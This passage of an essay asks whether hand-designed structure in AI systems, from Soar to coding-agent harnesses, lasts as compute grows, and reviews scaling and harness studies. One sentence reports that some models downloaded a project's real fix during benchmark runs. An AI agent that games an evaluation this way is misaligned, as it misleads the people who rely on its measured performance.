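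Tay and colleagues also fitted a slope for how much each design improved at predicting text as compute grew. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, even though other designs sometimes beat it with the same amount of compute. Close variants of the transformer had slopes of 0.43 to 0.50. A convolutional design had a slope of 0.32, and Performer, which approximates part of the transformer to reduce computation, had a slope of 0.25.

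These slopes are uncertain. Tay and colleagues say they scaled up their largest model poorly, and the shared training set-up came from earlier work on ordinary transformers, so it may have favoured them. Still, the differences are large and contradict the idea that every reasonable network improves at the same rate.

Convolution did badly here, although it is the built-in structure that Sutton accepts in vision. It assumes that nearby inputs matter most, which is useful for images because an edge in a photograph depends mostly on nearby pixels. The assumption is harmful in language, where a pronoun may refer to someone mentioned several sentences earlier.

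Even in vision, the advantage of built-in structure may shrink. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how closely networks resemble the parts of primates' brains that recognise objects. Convolutional networks strongly resembled these regions even before training. Less structured networks needed more data to match the convolutional ones, but training on larger datasets eventually reduced the differences. This measures likeness to a brain, not accuracy, but it is a clear case of more data making up for less built-in structure.

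### Symmetry in physics

The best evidence that structure can last comes from physics. If someone rotates a scene in which blocks fall and collide, the correct prediction rotates with it. A network with this rule built in is called equivariant:

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the scene, *g* is a rotation or other movement, and *f* is the network. Rotating the scene and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then rotating the prediction. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

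Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar layout. Both had to predict how simulated objects would move. The researchers tried several network sizes at each training budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and fitted these curves for the best result at each budget:

- ordinary transformer: error = 1.03 × *C*^-0.268
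- equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 × *C*^-0.236

In these formulas, *C* is the number of operations. The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary network at every budget tested. The ordinary network's slope looks slightly steeper, but the difference is well within measurement uncertainty.

If the slopes are really equal, symmetry will always halve the error. If the fitted numbers are exactly right, the curves will instead cross at about 10²⁷ operations, more than twice what it took to train Grok 4. That estimate deserves little trust, because the crossing point is a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The experiment supports a lasting advantage over the range tested but doesn't show what happens far beyond it.

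The equivariant network's lead also depends on measuring compute in operations rather than hours. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same nominal operation count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant network used graphics processors less efficiently. According to the fitted curve, ten times as much compute would cut the ordinary transformer's error by a factor of about 1.9, which would nearly erase the lead. Engineers might fix the inefficiency, but until they do, a company could reasonably choose the ordinary transformer.

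When data was limited, Brehmer and colleagues could also make up for the lack of built-in symmetry by training the ordinary transformer on rotated and shifted copies of each scene. After enough passes through the data, it did as well as the equivariant one. They note that prominent systems for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules use this method instead of building in the symmetry.

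A later study in molecular modelling, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found a bigger role for symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The networks used four designs, which represented geometry in increasing detail.

| Design | Slope with compute | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
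| --- | --- | --- |
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| Directions in space (EGNN) | 0.17 | 33% |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms (GemNet-OC) | 0.26 | 44% |
| More detailed geometric quantities (eSEN) | 0.40 | 60% |

Here structure changed the slope, and in the opposite direction from what the bitter lesson predicts. The fitted curves for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 10¹⁶ operations, and eSEN, which has richer built-in geometry, does better above that point. The slopes also increased with the amount of structure when the researchers measured training time instead of operations, so the result holds even after accounting for slower hardware use.

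Training the unstructured network to respect the symmetry did not work as well as building the symmetry in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the network on rotated copies of the data in one experiment and penalised it for predictions that broke the symmetry in another. Its slope stayed at about 0.14 in both.

The four designs differ in more than symmetry, so the table isn't a clean test of it. A comparison within eSEN is more convincing, because the slope also rose when the researchers let it represent more detailed geometry. A bigger weakness is that ordinary transformers were too unstable to train on this task, so the researchers used a simpler network as the unstructured rival. A well-tuned transformer might have had a steeper slope. Every model also had to fit on one graphics processor, so the results could be very different at industrial scale.

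### Which functions have to be written?

These experiments changed how networks represent the world or pass information around, whereas Soar's structure mostly controls what the system thinks about and when it stops. *Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, August 2026) tested functions of this kind in a small cognitive architecture built from neural networks, with 4 to 6 million weights. It examined whether each function emerged from training or had to be written explicitly.

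The system had to work out the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements, and it could vary the number of steps it used on each problem. The researchers randomly chose 15% of the problems to be worth eight points and made the rest worth one. With a limited total number of steps, a sensible strategy would be to use more of them on the eight-point problems when extra steps were likely to help.

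Training taught the system to solve the problems but not to allocate its effort sensibly. It had an almost perfect signal of each problem's value, yet its effort was unrelated to value (a correlation of −0.01). The researchers then wrote a rule that multiplies a problem's value by the estimated chance of solving it in a given number of steps, subtracts a penalty for those steps, and picks the number of steps with the highest result. With this rule, the system earned 69.8% of the available points, compared with 54.6% when it accounted only for difficulty.

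Arrabal-Campos and colleagues trace the failure to what training rewards. Knowing a problem's value didn't help the network find the answer, so training partly erased that information from the network's internal state. Giving valuable problems more weight in training didn't fix this, and it lowered the network's accuracy on those problems from 93.1% to 78.6%.

The system also had a hand-built regulator, inspired by chemical signalling in the brain, that adjusted how much computation it used, but an ordinary learned component with the same inputs and outputs did at least as well. The rule for allocating steps did succeed, but it was partly learned, since the system estimated its chance of success from its own record.

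An audit found that what had looked like the largest effect came mostly from an inconsistency in how the researchers read the network's answers. When the network decided for itself when to stop, it seemed to earn 92.1% of the points, far more than with the written rule. But the researchers had read that version's answer from a blend of its internal states at many steps, as in training, and the other versions' answers from a single state. When they read every version the same way, matching the number of steps to each problem added only about 0.1 percentage points. Comparisons of whole designs are vulnerable to this kind of mistake because the designs differ in so many ways.

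The experiment was run at only one small scale, so it can't show whether the written rule would keep its advantage in a larger network. The values were also unrelated to the content of the problems, which made them unusually easy to discard during training. A supporter of the bitter lesson could reasonably expect a larger system, rewarded for points instead of correct answers, to learn how to allocate its effort. The result does show that having the necessary information doesn't guarantee that a network will develop a useful control function.

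### From networks to Soar

The results on symmetry are evidence against the claim that hand-built structure is always outperformed given enough compute, but they are much weaker evidence that Soar's structure would have remained useful.

Rotational symmetry is a fact about the physical world, so building it in rules out only wrong answers, and more data will never contradict it. Soar's subgoals, separate memories and if-then rules are guesses about how to organise a mind. They are more like prospect theory, which improved predictions when data was scarce but limited their accuracy when data was plentiful. The comparison is loose, because prospect theory describes what people choose, while Soar's mechanisms are meant to make a system capable and could be useful for that without describing people accurately.

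The amount of computation the structure needs also matters. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant network used about ten times as many operations per weight as the ordinary one, but that multiple stayed the same as the networks grew, and the equivariant network needed fewer weights. In Soar, the computation needed to match a rule can grow exponentially with the number of objects the rule mentions. Structure can keep its early advantage if it increases computation by a fixed multiple, but will lose it if the added computation grows faster than the benefits.

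Finally, the symmetric networks learned by the same general method as the models they were compared with, whereas the experiments on Soar never combined its structure with a better learner than chunking. The NetHack results are weak evidence that hand-built structure helps less as the learner improves.

The hand-written rule for allocating steps is the closest match in these studies to Soar's decision procedure. Both compare preferences to choose among possible mental actions. The rule helped, but it was a single formula on top of a trained network, while Soar relied on hand-written or chunked rules for nearly everything it did.

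## What does each explanation predict for AI systems engineered today?

Engineers now build something much like a cognitive architecture around language models. A language model only takes in and produces text, so to make it fix software or play a game, engineers put it inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop until it finishes the task. People still write most harnesses by hand, and the three explanations of Soar's decline make different predictions about how long that work will stay useful.

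### What agents have in common with Soar

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the bug report, a description of the available tools and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as searching the code for a function's name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop resembles Soar's decision cycle.

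Sumers and colleagues turned this resemblance into a general framework for describing agents. The main parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Function | Soar | Language agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory | Symbolic statements about the current situation | The text that the model receives at each step |
| Memory for facts | Semantic memory | Documents or a database that the agent can search |
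| Memory for experiences | Episodic memory | Stored records of earlier actions and results |
| Know-how | Production rules | The model's weights and the harness's code |
| Choice of action | Rules propose and rank operators, then a fixed procedure picks one | The model proposes an action and usually makes the choice too |
| Learning | Chunking and reinforcement learning | Saving notes, or training the model further |

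Sumers and colleagues also describe a language model as a probabilistic production system. A production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another. A language model does something similar when it continues a text, except that it gives each possible continuation a probability. Unlike one of Soar's chunks, a language model can respond to a situation that only resembles what it has seen. The disadvantage is that people can't read its billions of weights the way they can read a production rule.

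*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should copy older designs. One example is a planner with six modules, loosely based on theories of the brain's prefrontal cortex. Separate calls to a language model break down the task, propose actions, look for errors, predict results, evaluate them and coordinate the rest. This planner did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But the paper also describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which companies train to write out long chains of thought, as a design with only one module. A model that has learned to plan and check its work in this way may not need a separate module for each step.

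The resemblance to Soar therefore only partly vindicates it. Soar's designers drew up a good list of functions, but any system that acts over a long period needs some way to remember and to choose, and Sutton's own designs include much of the same list. Soar's mechanisms, such as rules that must match completely, impasses and chunking, were more distinctive. Most language agents have none of these mechanisms and perform the same functions mainly with learned content.

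### Three predictions

If the bitter-lesson explanation is right, each hand-built part of a harness should help for a while and then stop helping as models improve. Simple harnesses should catch up with elaborate ones, and engineers should end up deleting much of what they wrote.

The resource explanation predicts that well-funded structure will keep its advantage. Soar never had enough engineers to test this prediction, but harnesses do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) notes that popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day.

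The particular-design explanation predicts different results for different parts of a system. An automatic test that can check thousands of attempted solutions should remain useful, because more computation means more attempts to check. A fixed sequence of steps that a programmer wrote to guide a weak model doesn't benefit from extra computation in this way, and a stronger model may do better without it.

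The bitter-lesson and particular-design explanations both predict that some parts will become useless. They disagree about whether any hand-built part will last.

### Coding agents from 2024 to 2026

The longest record comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests.

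In 2024 a better interface made a large difference. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The editor rejected changes with obvious errors and prompted the model to try again. With this interface the model solved 18% of a 300-task version of SWE-bench, compared with 11% with only an ordinary command line.

Some of their structure made the model perform worse. One version of the search tool showed results one at a time, as many programs for people do. The model tended to go through every result, which used up its budget. It solved 12% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no special search tool.

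In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) later reached 32% on the same tasks by taking most decisions away from the model. Their program followed fixed steps: find the code that needs changing, write several possible fixes, then use tests to choose among them. They argued that models of the time were easily confused when choosing their own actions, and that an early mistake could spoil everything after it. The program beat every open-source agent then available and cost 70 cents per task.

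Xia and colleagues presented this as a victory for simplicity, and the program was simpler than most agents. But it also built in more of the programmers' ideas about how to fix a bug, because the model no longer decided what to do next. If the bitter lesson is right, this advantage should have been temporary.

The team behind SWE-agent then wrote a much smaller harness, mini-SWE-agent. It gives the model a command line and no other tools, and SWE-bench (2025) puts its main component at fewer than 100 lines of code. The model decides for itself when to search, edit, test and stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, collects scores for this harness and fuller ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) includes these results, with the best score from a fuller harness in the third column:

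| Model | Minimal harness | Fuller harness | Difference in points | Share of failures avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

All these models came out in 2025, and the difference in points shrank quickly, as the bitter lesson predicts. Some of the shrinkage is arithmetic, because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The last column adjusts for this by showing the share of the minimal harness's failures that the fuller harness avoided. That share hardly fell for the Claude models, so the evidence for a steady decline depends heavily on one model from another company. The best fuller harness was also the vendor's own in every row, and according to the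 survey, the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

### Changing only the harness

Liu and Han ran a better-controlled comparison in 2026. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full commercial-style products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also cut off internet access, because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the project's real fix in 71% of their early attempts.

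No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 with the minimal harness, 36 or 37 with Claude Code and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it solved 93.1% with the minimal harness and 95.1% with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over four models, the minimal harness and Claude Code scored within 0.2 points of each other, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every step.

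The repeated runs show that a harness can easily look better by luck. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome (success or failure) on 13% of the hard tasks, but so did running the same harness again. Changing the model changed the outcome on 26%.

These results fit the prediction that simple harnesses catch up, but they don't show that elaborate harnesses only help weak models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model in the study, solved slightly more of the hard tasks with the minimal harness than with either product. The choice of harness did sometimes matter. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the minimal harness on the hard tasks.

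*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result on 642 tasks that are harder to game. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The figure for models is low partly because the models were fairly close in ability. Epoch AI had earlier judged that the harness determines performance on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's abilities do. That judgement still holds if the harness is broken. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a crude connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a proper one.

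Harnesses can differ far more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

The resource explanation does poorly here. It predicts that hand-built structure should produce better results now that it has plenty of money and engineers behind it. Ben Sghaier (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one harness. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching gain in quality. Some of the engineering may have gone into things a benchmark doesn't measure, such as convenience or security. But it did not produce the growing ability that defenders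 of Soar would hope to see from a well-funded architecture.

### Which parts stop helping?

Comparisons of whole harnesses can miss the benefit of a useful part when a harmful part offsets it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the parts of a purpose-built harness one at a time. It tests three sizes of model from the same family, Nemotron-3, which makes it easier to see how the value of each part changes with the model's ability. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

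| Harness | 30 billion weights | 120 billion | 550 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Without the planning tool | 13.6% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| Command line only | 10.2% | 42.4% | 69.4% |

The planning tool made the model write down a plan and keep it up to date. It nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate but did not improve the accuracy of the larger ones. It also cut the largest model's costs by about 30%, mostly by preventing unnecessary checks after the model made its changes. Special tools for reading, searching and editing files also helped the smallest model but slightly hurt the largest, which could combine several operations in one command.

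This is close to what the bitter lesson predicts, and it resembles the NetHack experiment in which labelled routines helped a basic network more than a transformer. However, a small model is not quite like an old one. The smallest model struggled with the command line partly because of its training, since it kept calling tools that the harness no longer offered. Mistral-Medium-3.5, from another model family, also broke the pattern. Its success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 68.6% to 45.4% without the special tools, but it did better without them on a set of command-line tasks. How much structure a model needs seems to depend on both its capability and what its developers trained it to do.

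The evidence on memory is more mixed. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task exceeds that limit, the harness can delete old results or replace them with a summary. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, doing this raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points. At 128,000 tokens the gain was only 2.7 points, because most tasks fitted within the limit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which better management of a tight limit raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

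Larger limits thus remove much of the need for this part of the harness. But people give agents longer tasks as models improve, and a task that lasts for weeks could exceed any practical limit. Engineers may therefore keep adding some form of external memory, even if each version becomes unnecessary for the tasks it was built for.

Fan and colleagues also tested a tool that let the model retrieve old results after the harness had removed them. This tool is the closest thing in their harness to Soar's episodic memory. The stronger models almost never used it, and it did not improve accuracy. This version of the function was therefore not worth having, even though the function is on the old list and sounds obviously useful.

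Even the smallest harness depends on a lot of structure that people built. The command line gives a model access to decades of software for searching files, comparing versions and running tests. Programmers wrote these tools for their own use, and the tools help weak and strong programmers alike. The loss in value was mainly in the extra layer that guided models in using them.

### Pokémon

Games provide the best recent evidence for elaborate harnesses. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition to reach and defeat the first major opponent in *Pokémon Emerald* as quickly as possible. The agent has to explore towns and forests, win battles and keep track of its task over thousands of actions, and the game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action.

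Leading language models made effectively no progress by themselves. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations with characters. General coding harnesses, including Claude Code, also lost track of where they were in the game. The same models succeeded when the organisers gave them a harness made for the task, with a program for finding routes on the map, separate agents for battles and puzzles, and a central agent that kept a plan of the whole journey. With this harness, the fastest model took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player.

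The comparison with no harness is weak evidence, because a model without any memory could hardly finish a game this long. The failure of the coding harnesses is more informative, since they do have memory and a control loop. In this case the particular structure mattered, and structure that suited coding did not work well for the game.

But the best systems replaced most of this structure with learning. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the route. Heatz won in 40 minutes 13 seconds. Its developers used a language model to divide the task into smaller goals and write a script for each. They trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The runner-up used reinforcement learning throughout, with rewards for reaching each milestone. The fastest language model that played through a harness took 1 hour 29 minutes.

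Heatz's approach fits both halves of Sutton's argument. The scripts gave the networks a good start, and learning then took over. The result also depended on speed, because a small network can press buttons while a large model is still writing out its reasoning. One team that used a language model in a harness needed only 649 actions to Heatz's 1,608, but came fifth because each action took so long.

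The competition is already old by the standards of language models. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) reports that newer models could reach the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. The best, Claude Opus 5, took about four times as many game frames as the human record. *Blue* is a different game from *Emerald*, so the result doesn't show how much less help the newer models would need in *Emerald*.

### Mathematics

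Specialised systems led in mathematics only briefly. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaGeometry 2 also relied on a hand-written program for geometrical deductions. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

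This counts against specialised design more than hand-built knowledge, because AlphaProof had itself learned to find proofs through search and reinforcement learning. General models have since moved on to research mathematics, and people still check many of the models' proofs with Lean, the program that checked AlphaProof's.

Lean is evidence against the view that built-in structure never lasts. People designed its logic, and volunteers wrote most of its main library, which contains more than a million lines of definitions and theorems. Better models have made Lean more useful, because they produce more proofs than people have time to check. Lean only rejects arguments that don't follow and doesn't tell a model how to find a proof, so a stronger model has nothing to gain by working around it. A project's tests similarly check the work of coding agents, though a faulty program can pass an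 incomplete set of tests.

People built Lean by hand, so its survival favours the particular-design explanation over the broadest form of the bitter lesson, even though Sutton could correctly reply that a proof checker lets search and learning use more computation.

### Harnesses that people don't design

Some researchers now use search and learning to produce the harness itself. According to *HarnessBridge* (2026), an earlier system, Meta-Harness, searches over possible harness behaviours. HarnessBridge instead trains a small model (0.8 billion weights) to make the harness's decisions for much larger models. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studies harnesses that adapt themselves to different models and programming languages. Until now, people have often adapted harnesses to each language by hand.

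If these methods succeed, agents will keep separate memories, tools and control procedures, but people will no longer choose the details. That outcome would support Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery instead of their results. It would also mean that Soar's designers were right that structure matters but wrong to think that people should design it.

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues doubt that automatic design will suit every field. They accept that genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning have already produced successful agents, but the number of possible designs is enormous, and testing them requires a lot of data. Engineers can get that data in a coding project by running its tests thousands of times, but a hospital can't try thousands of agents on patients. When testing is limited in this way, they argue, designs from cognitive science give engineers a sensible place to start,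 and people can understand the result.

Their argument is strongest where feedback is scarce, since Sutton's methods have the least information to use there, and it gets weaker as simulations improve. However, a design that automatic search finds for one model may not suit the next, just as the Evolved Transformer lost its early lead at larger sizes. Engineers may have to repeat the search for each new model, which is easier than redesigning the harness by hand but still takes computation.

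### Modular designs still under test

Yann LeCun is making a larger bet on hand-designed structure. In 2022 he proposed an architecture with separate modules for perception, short-term memory, predicting the results of actions, judging how undesirable those results are, and choosing what to do. Another module adjusts the others to suit the current task. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop AI along these lines.

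Neural networks would learn most of what these modules contain, so LeCun's plan avoids the hand-written rules that Soar relied on. But he has decided in advance how to divide the system into modules, and he would also fix some of its basic drives by hand. If the design outperforms general models with similar computation and data, it will be good evidence against the claim that hand-designed mechanisms always lose. If it falls behind despite generous funding, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation for the failures of other modular designs. Either result could partly reflect the choice of training data, because LeCun is also betting on learning from video and other sensory data instead of mainly from text.

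In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues suggest adding a transformer to an architecture such as Soar as a component for learning and memory, and training it continuously on the agent's own experience. This would combine much of Soar's structure with a better learner than chunking, which the earlier experiments on Soar did not do.

### When is building in structure a good bet?

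The safest structure, like Lean or rotational symmetry, rules out only wrong answers. A required sequence of steps is riskier, because it may also rule out a good solution that its designer didn't think of.

A part of an AI system that can't use more computation may still be useful today, but its advantage is unlikely to grow. With a hundred times more computation, a test suite could check a hundred times as many attempts, while a better-worded instruction to make a plan would do exactly what it does now.

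Some parts of an AI system give the model things that better reasoning can't provide, such as access to files, a record of last month's work or a way to press a button in time. Models should need these parts for longer than they need advice about how to think. The details will still change, as they did when models could take in more text at once and summarising old results lost most of its benefit.

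Other structure can be worth building if the deadline is short or the model has to be cheap to run. The planning tool nearly doubled the success of Nemotron's smallest version, though it did not improve the accuracy of the largest. An engineer who needs to run that small model this year should use the tool but keep it separate enough to remove and retest with every new model. The test needs enough tasks to detect a difference. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time. With 445 tasks, an engineer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

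## What experiment would settle the question?

Nobody has compared Soar's structure with a plain learning system at equal cost and at several scales. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, argues that most of the debate over scale and structure has consisted of assertions and isolated demonstrations. A controlled experiment is now much cheaper because AI agents can do much of the engineering that Soar never received.

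### Four systems at several budgets

The experiment would need four systems:

- *Original Soar* keeps its production rules, impasses, subgoals and chunking, and uses the fastest available software for matching rules.
- *Hybrid Soar* keeps the impasses, subgoals and separate memories, but a neural network proposes and ranks the operators and learns from the results.
- *The plain learner* is the same kind of network without any of Soar's structure.
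- *The alternative design* puts the same network inside a different hand-designed structure, such as the modules that LeCun proposes.

What matters is how the other three systems do against the plain learner as budgets grow.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
| --- | --- |
| Resource | Original Soar keeps pace with the plain learner |
| Particular-design | Original Soar falls behind, but hybrid Soar or the alternative design keeps pace |
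| Bitter-lesson | All three hand-designed systems fall behind, including any that start ahead |

If hybrid Soar keeps pace, the main fault was in chunking and exact rule matching. If only the alternative design keeps pace, Soar's way of organising thought was also at fault. If neither does, the result would favour the bitter lesson, but it would be less conclusive than the other two because a third hand-designed structure might still succeed.

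Budgets should be set in money, because a step of rule matching and an operation on a graphics processor aren't comparable. Each team could then buy the hardware that suits its system. With five budgets from $10 to $100,000 and five repeats of each run, the four systems would cost about $2.2 million, plus the engineering. Over this ten-thousandfold range, the structured system's error in the earlier example of crossing curves would go from 50% below its rival's to 21% below, so researchers could see the lead shrinking long before the curves crossed.

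A team can easily mismeasure a slope by tuning its system only at a small training budget. The settings will suit larger budgets less well, so the slope will partly reflect bad tuning. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, describes networks trained to identify which particles had produced the sprays of debris in a collider. The best learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) and batch size (how many examples each step uses) both changed as the training budget grew.

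The guide describes a well-known case in which one study of language models concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute, and a later one found *C*^0.5. With a hundred times more compute, the first formula gives a model 29 times larger and the second a model 10 times larger. Researchers have traced the difference to how the studies counted weights, mismatched training schedules and uneven tuning.

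Each team should therefore retune its system at every budget and count the tuning against that budget. The teams may also have to exclude the smallest runs when they fit the slopes. In the physics task, error settled into a power law only after a few hundred million examples, and smaller runs were of little use for predicting larger ones.

### Tasks and criteria

The experiment could use simulated worlds whose laws a program generates at random after both teams have finished their designs. An agent would have to find out how objects behave, remember where it saw them and plan how to use them. This would be a fairer test than puzzles, which would favour Soar, or text prediction, which would favour neural networks. Nobody could write rules for such a world in advance, and no training text would describe it.

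The experiment could use two of the criteria that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests for tasks comparing people with AI systems. The tasks should call for broad abilities, and every participant should use the same interface. For example, a program can easily read a grid of integers, and people can view it as coloured squares. But a world of clean symbols would suit Soar, so some worlds should include noisy sensors.

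All four systems should get the same amount of experience and the same written instructions. The main comparison should exclude pretrained language models, because the human knowledge in them could hide the effect of the structure. A second comparison could give every system the same language model.

Both sides should also agree in advance on what "keeps pace" means, for example that a system's slope is at most 0.02 below the plain learner's. A difference of 0.02 would change the ratio of their errors by about a third over a millionfold increase in compute. Without such a threshold, each side could decide after seeing the curves whether a small difference mattered.

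### What would a bigger Soar consist of?

It isn't obvious how Soar would use a thousand times more compute. A neural network can have more weights and train on more data. Soar could practise more, though Doorenbos's program Dispatcher gained nothing measurable from 33 times as much practice. It could look further ahead, but with four possible moves at each step, a thousand times more compute adds only about five steps (4⁵ = 1,024). Or many copies of Soar could practise separately and pool their chunks. Soar's own team should choose how to use the extra compute. If they can't find a useful way, that would be evidence against the resource explanation.

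Engineering effort is harder to equalise. Neural networks already benefit from decades of work on chips, software and techniques, so equal hours from now on would not make the total effort equal. One solution is to plot a second set of curves showing performance as engineering hours increase, with compute fixed. If original Soar improves faster per hour than the plain learner, its supporters could reasonably blame its current position on past neglect.

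Each system needs a team that wants it to win, because researchers have little reason to spend months improving a baseline they hope to beat. Some recent comparisons with Soar have used very weak versions of it.

The teams would also need to decide how much Soar can change before it stops being Soar. They could list its defining mechanisms beforehand, starting with the sequence of impasse, subgoal and learning from the solution, because Fan and Lan found no modern agent in their review that combined all of it. Hybrid Soar could keep this sequence and use a network to carry out each step. If a team had to remove the sequence to make the system scale, any success should be credited to the replacement, not to Soar.

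### Why this is easier in 2026

TacAir-Soar's developers wrote thousands of rules by hand. A language model can now draft rules from a description of the task, and coding agents can build simulators, rewrite slow software and run experiments.

AI agents also make it easier to equalise effort. A human team that has worked on one system brings what it learned, and its loyalties, to the next. Researchers can instead start a fresh copy of the same AI agent for each system, give each copy the same number of tokens, and repeat the process to see how much the results depend on luck.

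The same agent may still be better at some kinds of engineering than others. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked two leading language models to write Soar rules without an example, and neither produced a single working set for 100 puzzles. Newer models would probably do better, but they have still been trained on far more Python than Soar code. The agents working on Soar would need its manual, plenty of examples and a way to run their code.

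### Early attempts to combine Soar with language models

Yuan and colleagues provided that kind of help. They used water-jug puzzles with two or three jugs. One language model wrote the rules, Soar ran them, and another model suggested improvements based on the record of the run. With a single example and no help, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote working rules for 55% of the puzzles and a Qwen model for 66%. With the help, the Qwen model reached 91%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, reached 86%.

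The resulting rules were also efficient, taking an average of 14 to 16 decision cycles where the shortest solutions took about 8. Hand-written rules took about 27,000 cycles and solved 84% of the puzzles within the 500,000-cycle limit, but Yuan and colleagues had deliberately left them unoptimised. One of their hard puzzles uses jugs of 7 and 9 litres, which allow at most 80 combinations of whole litres (8 × 10), so a short ordinary program could check them all.

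The experiment shows that language models can do useful engineering for Soar. But it didn't test whether a language model could solve the same puzzles directly or by writing a solver in Python, so it doesn't show that Soar helped.

*Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (Zhu and Simmons, 2024) does include a comparison of this kind. Zhu and Simmons built a small cognitive architecture, with some ideas from Soar and ACT-R, for a robot in a simulated kitchen. They specified five kinds of task by hand, such as finding an object or slicing it. When no rule applied, GPT-4 chose an action and then wrote a general rule for similar situations. This produced 27 rules. They then moved to a different kitchen and compared the agent with GPT-4 choosing every action, using the same prompts.

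| Task | Successes, GPT-4 alone | Successes, with rules | Steps, GPT-4 alone | Steps, with rules | Tokens, GPT-4 alone | Tokens, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 54,754 | 917 |
| Slice an object | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 102,807 | 0 |
| Clear the countertops | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 18,925 | 0 |

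The rules saved nearly all the tokens at test time, although these counts exclude the tokens GPT-4 used to write them. They did not make the agent noticeably more capable, and they made it slower at clearing countertops. Under one rule, the agent put each object in an empty container, so it looked for a new cupboard every time, while GPT-4 alone put several objects in the same one. Like many of Soar's chunks, the rules mainly reduced the computation needed to do something the system could already do.

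*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the architecture itself might add ability. It describes a system that recommends films and local businesses. Soar begins with about 500 rules written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. When Soar reaches an impasse, such as a tie between two films, it sends the model a description of the problem and the candidates. Another program translates the model's answer into conditions and an action, which Soar stores as a new rule.

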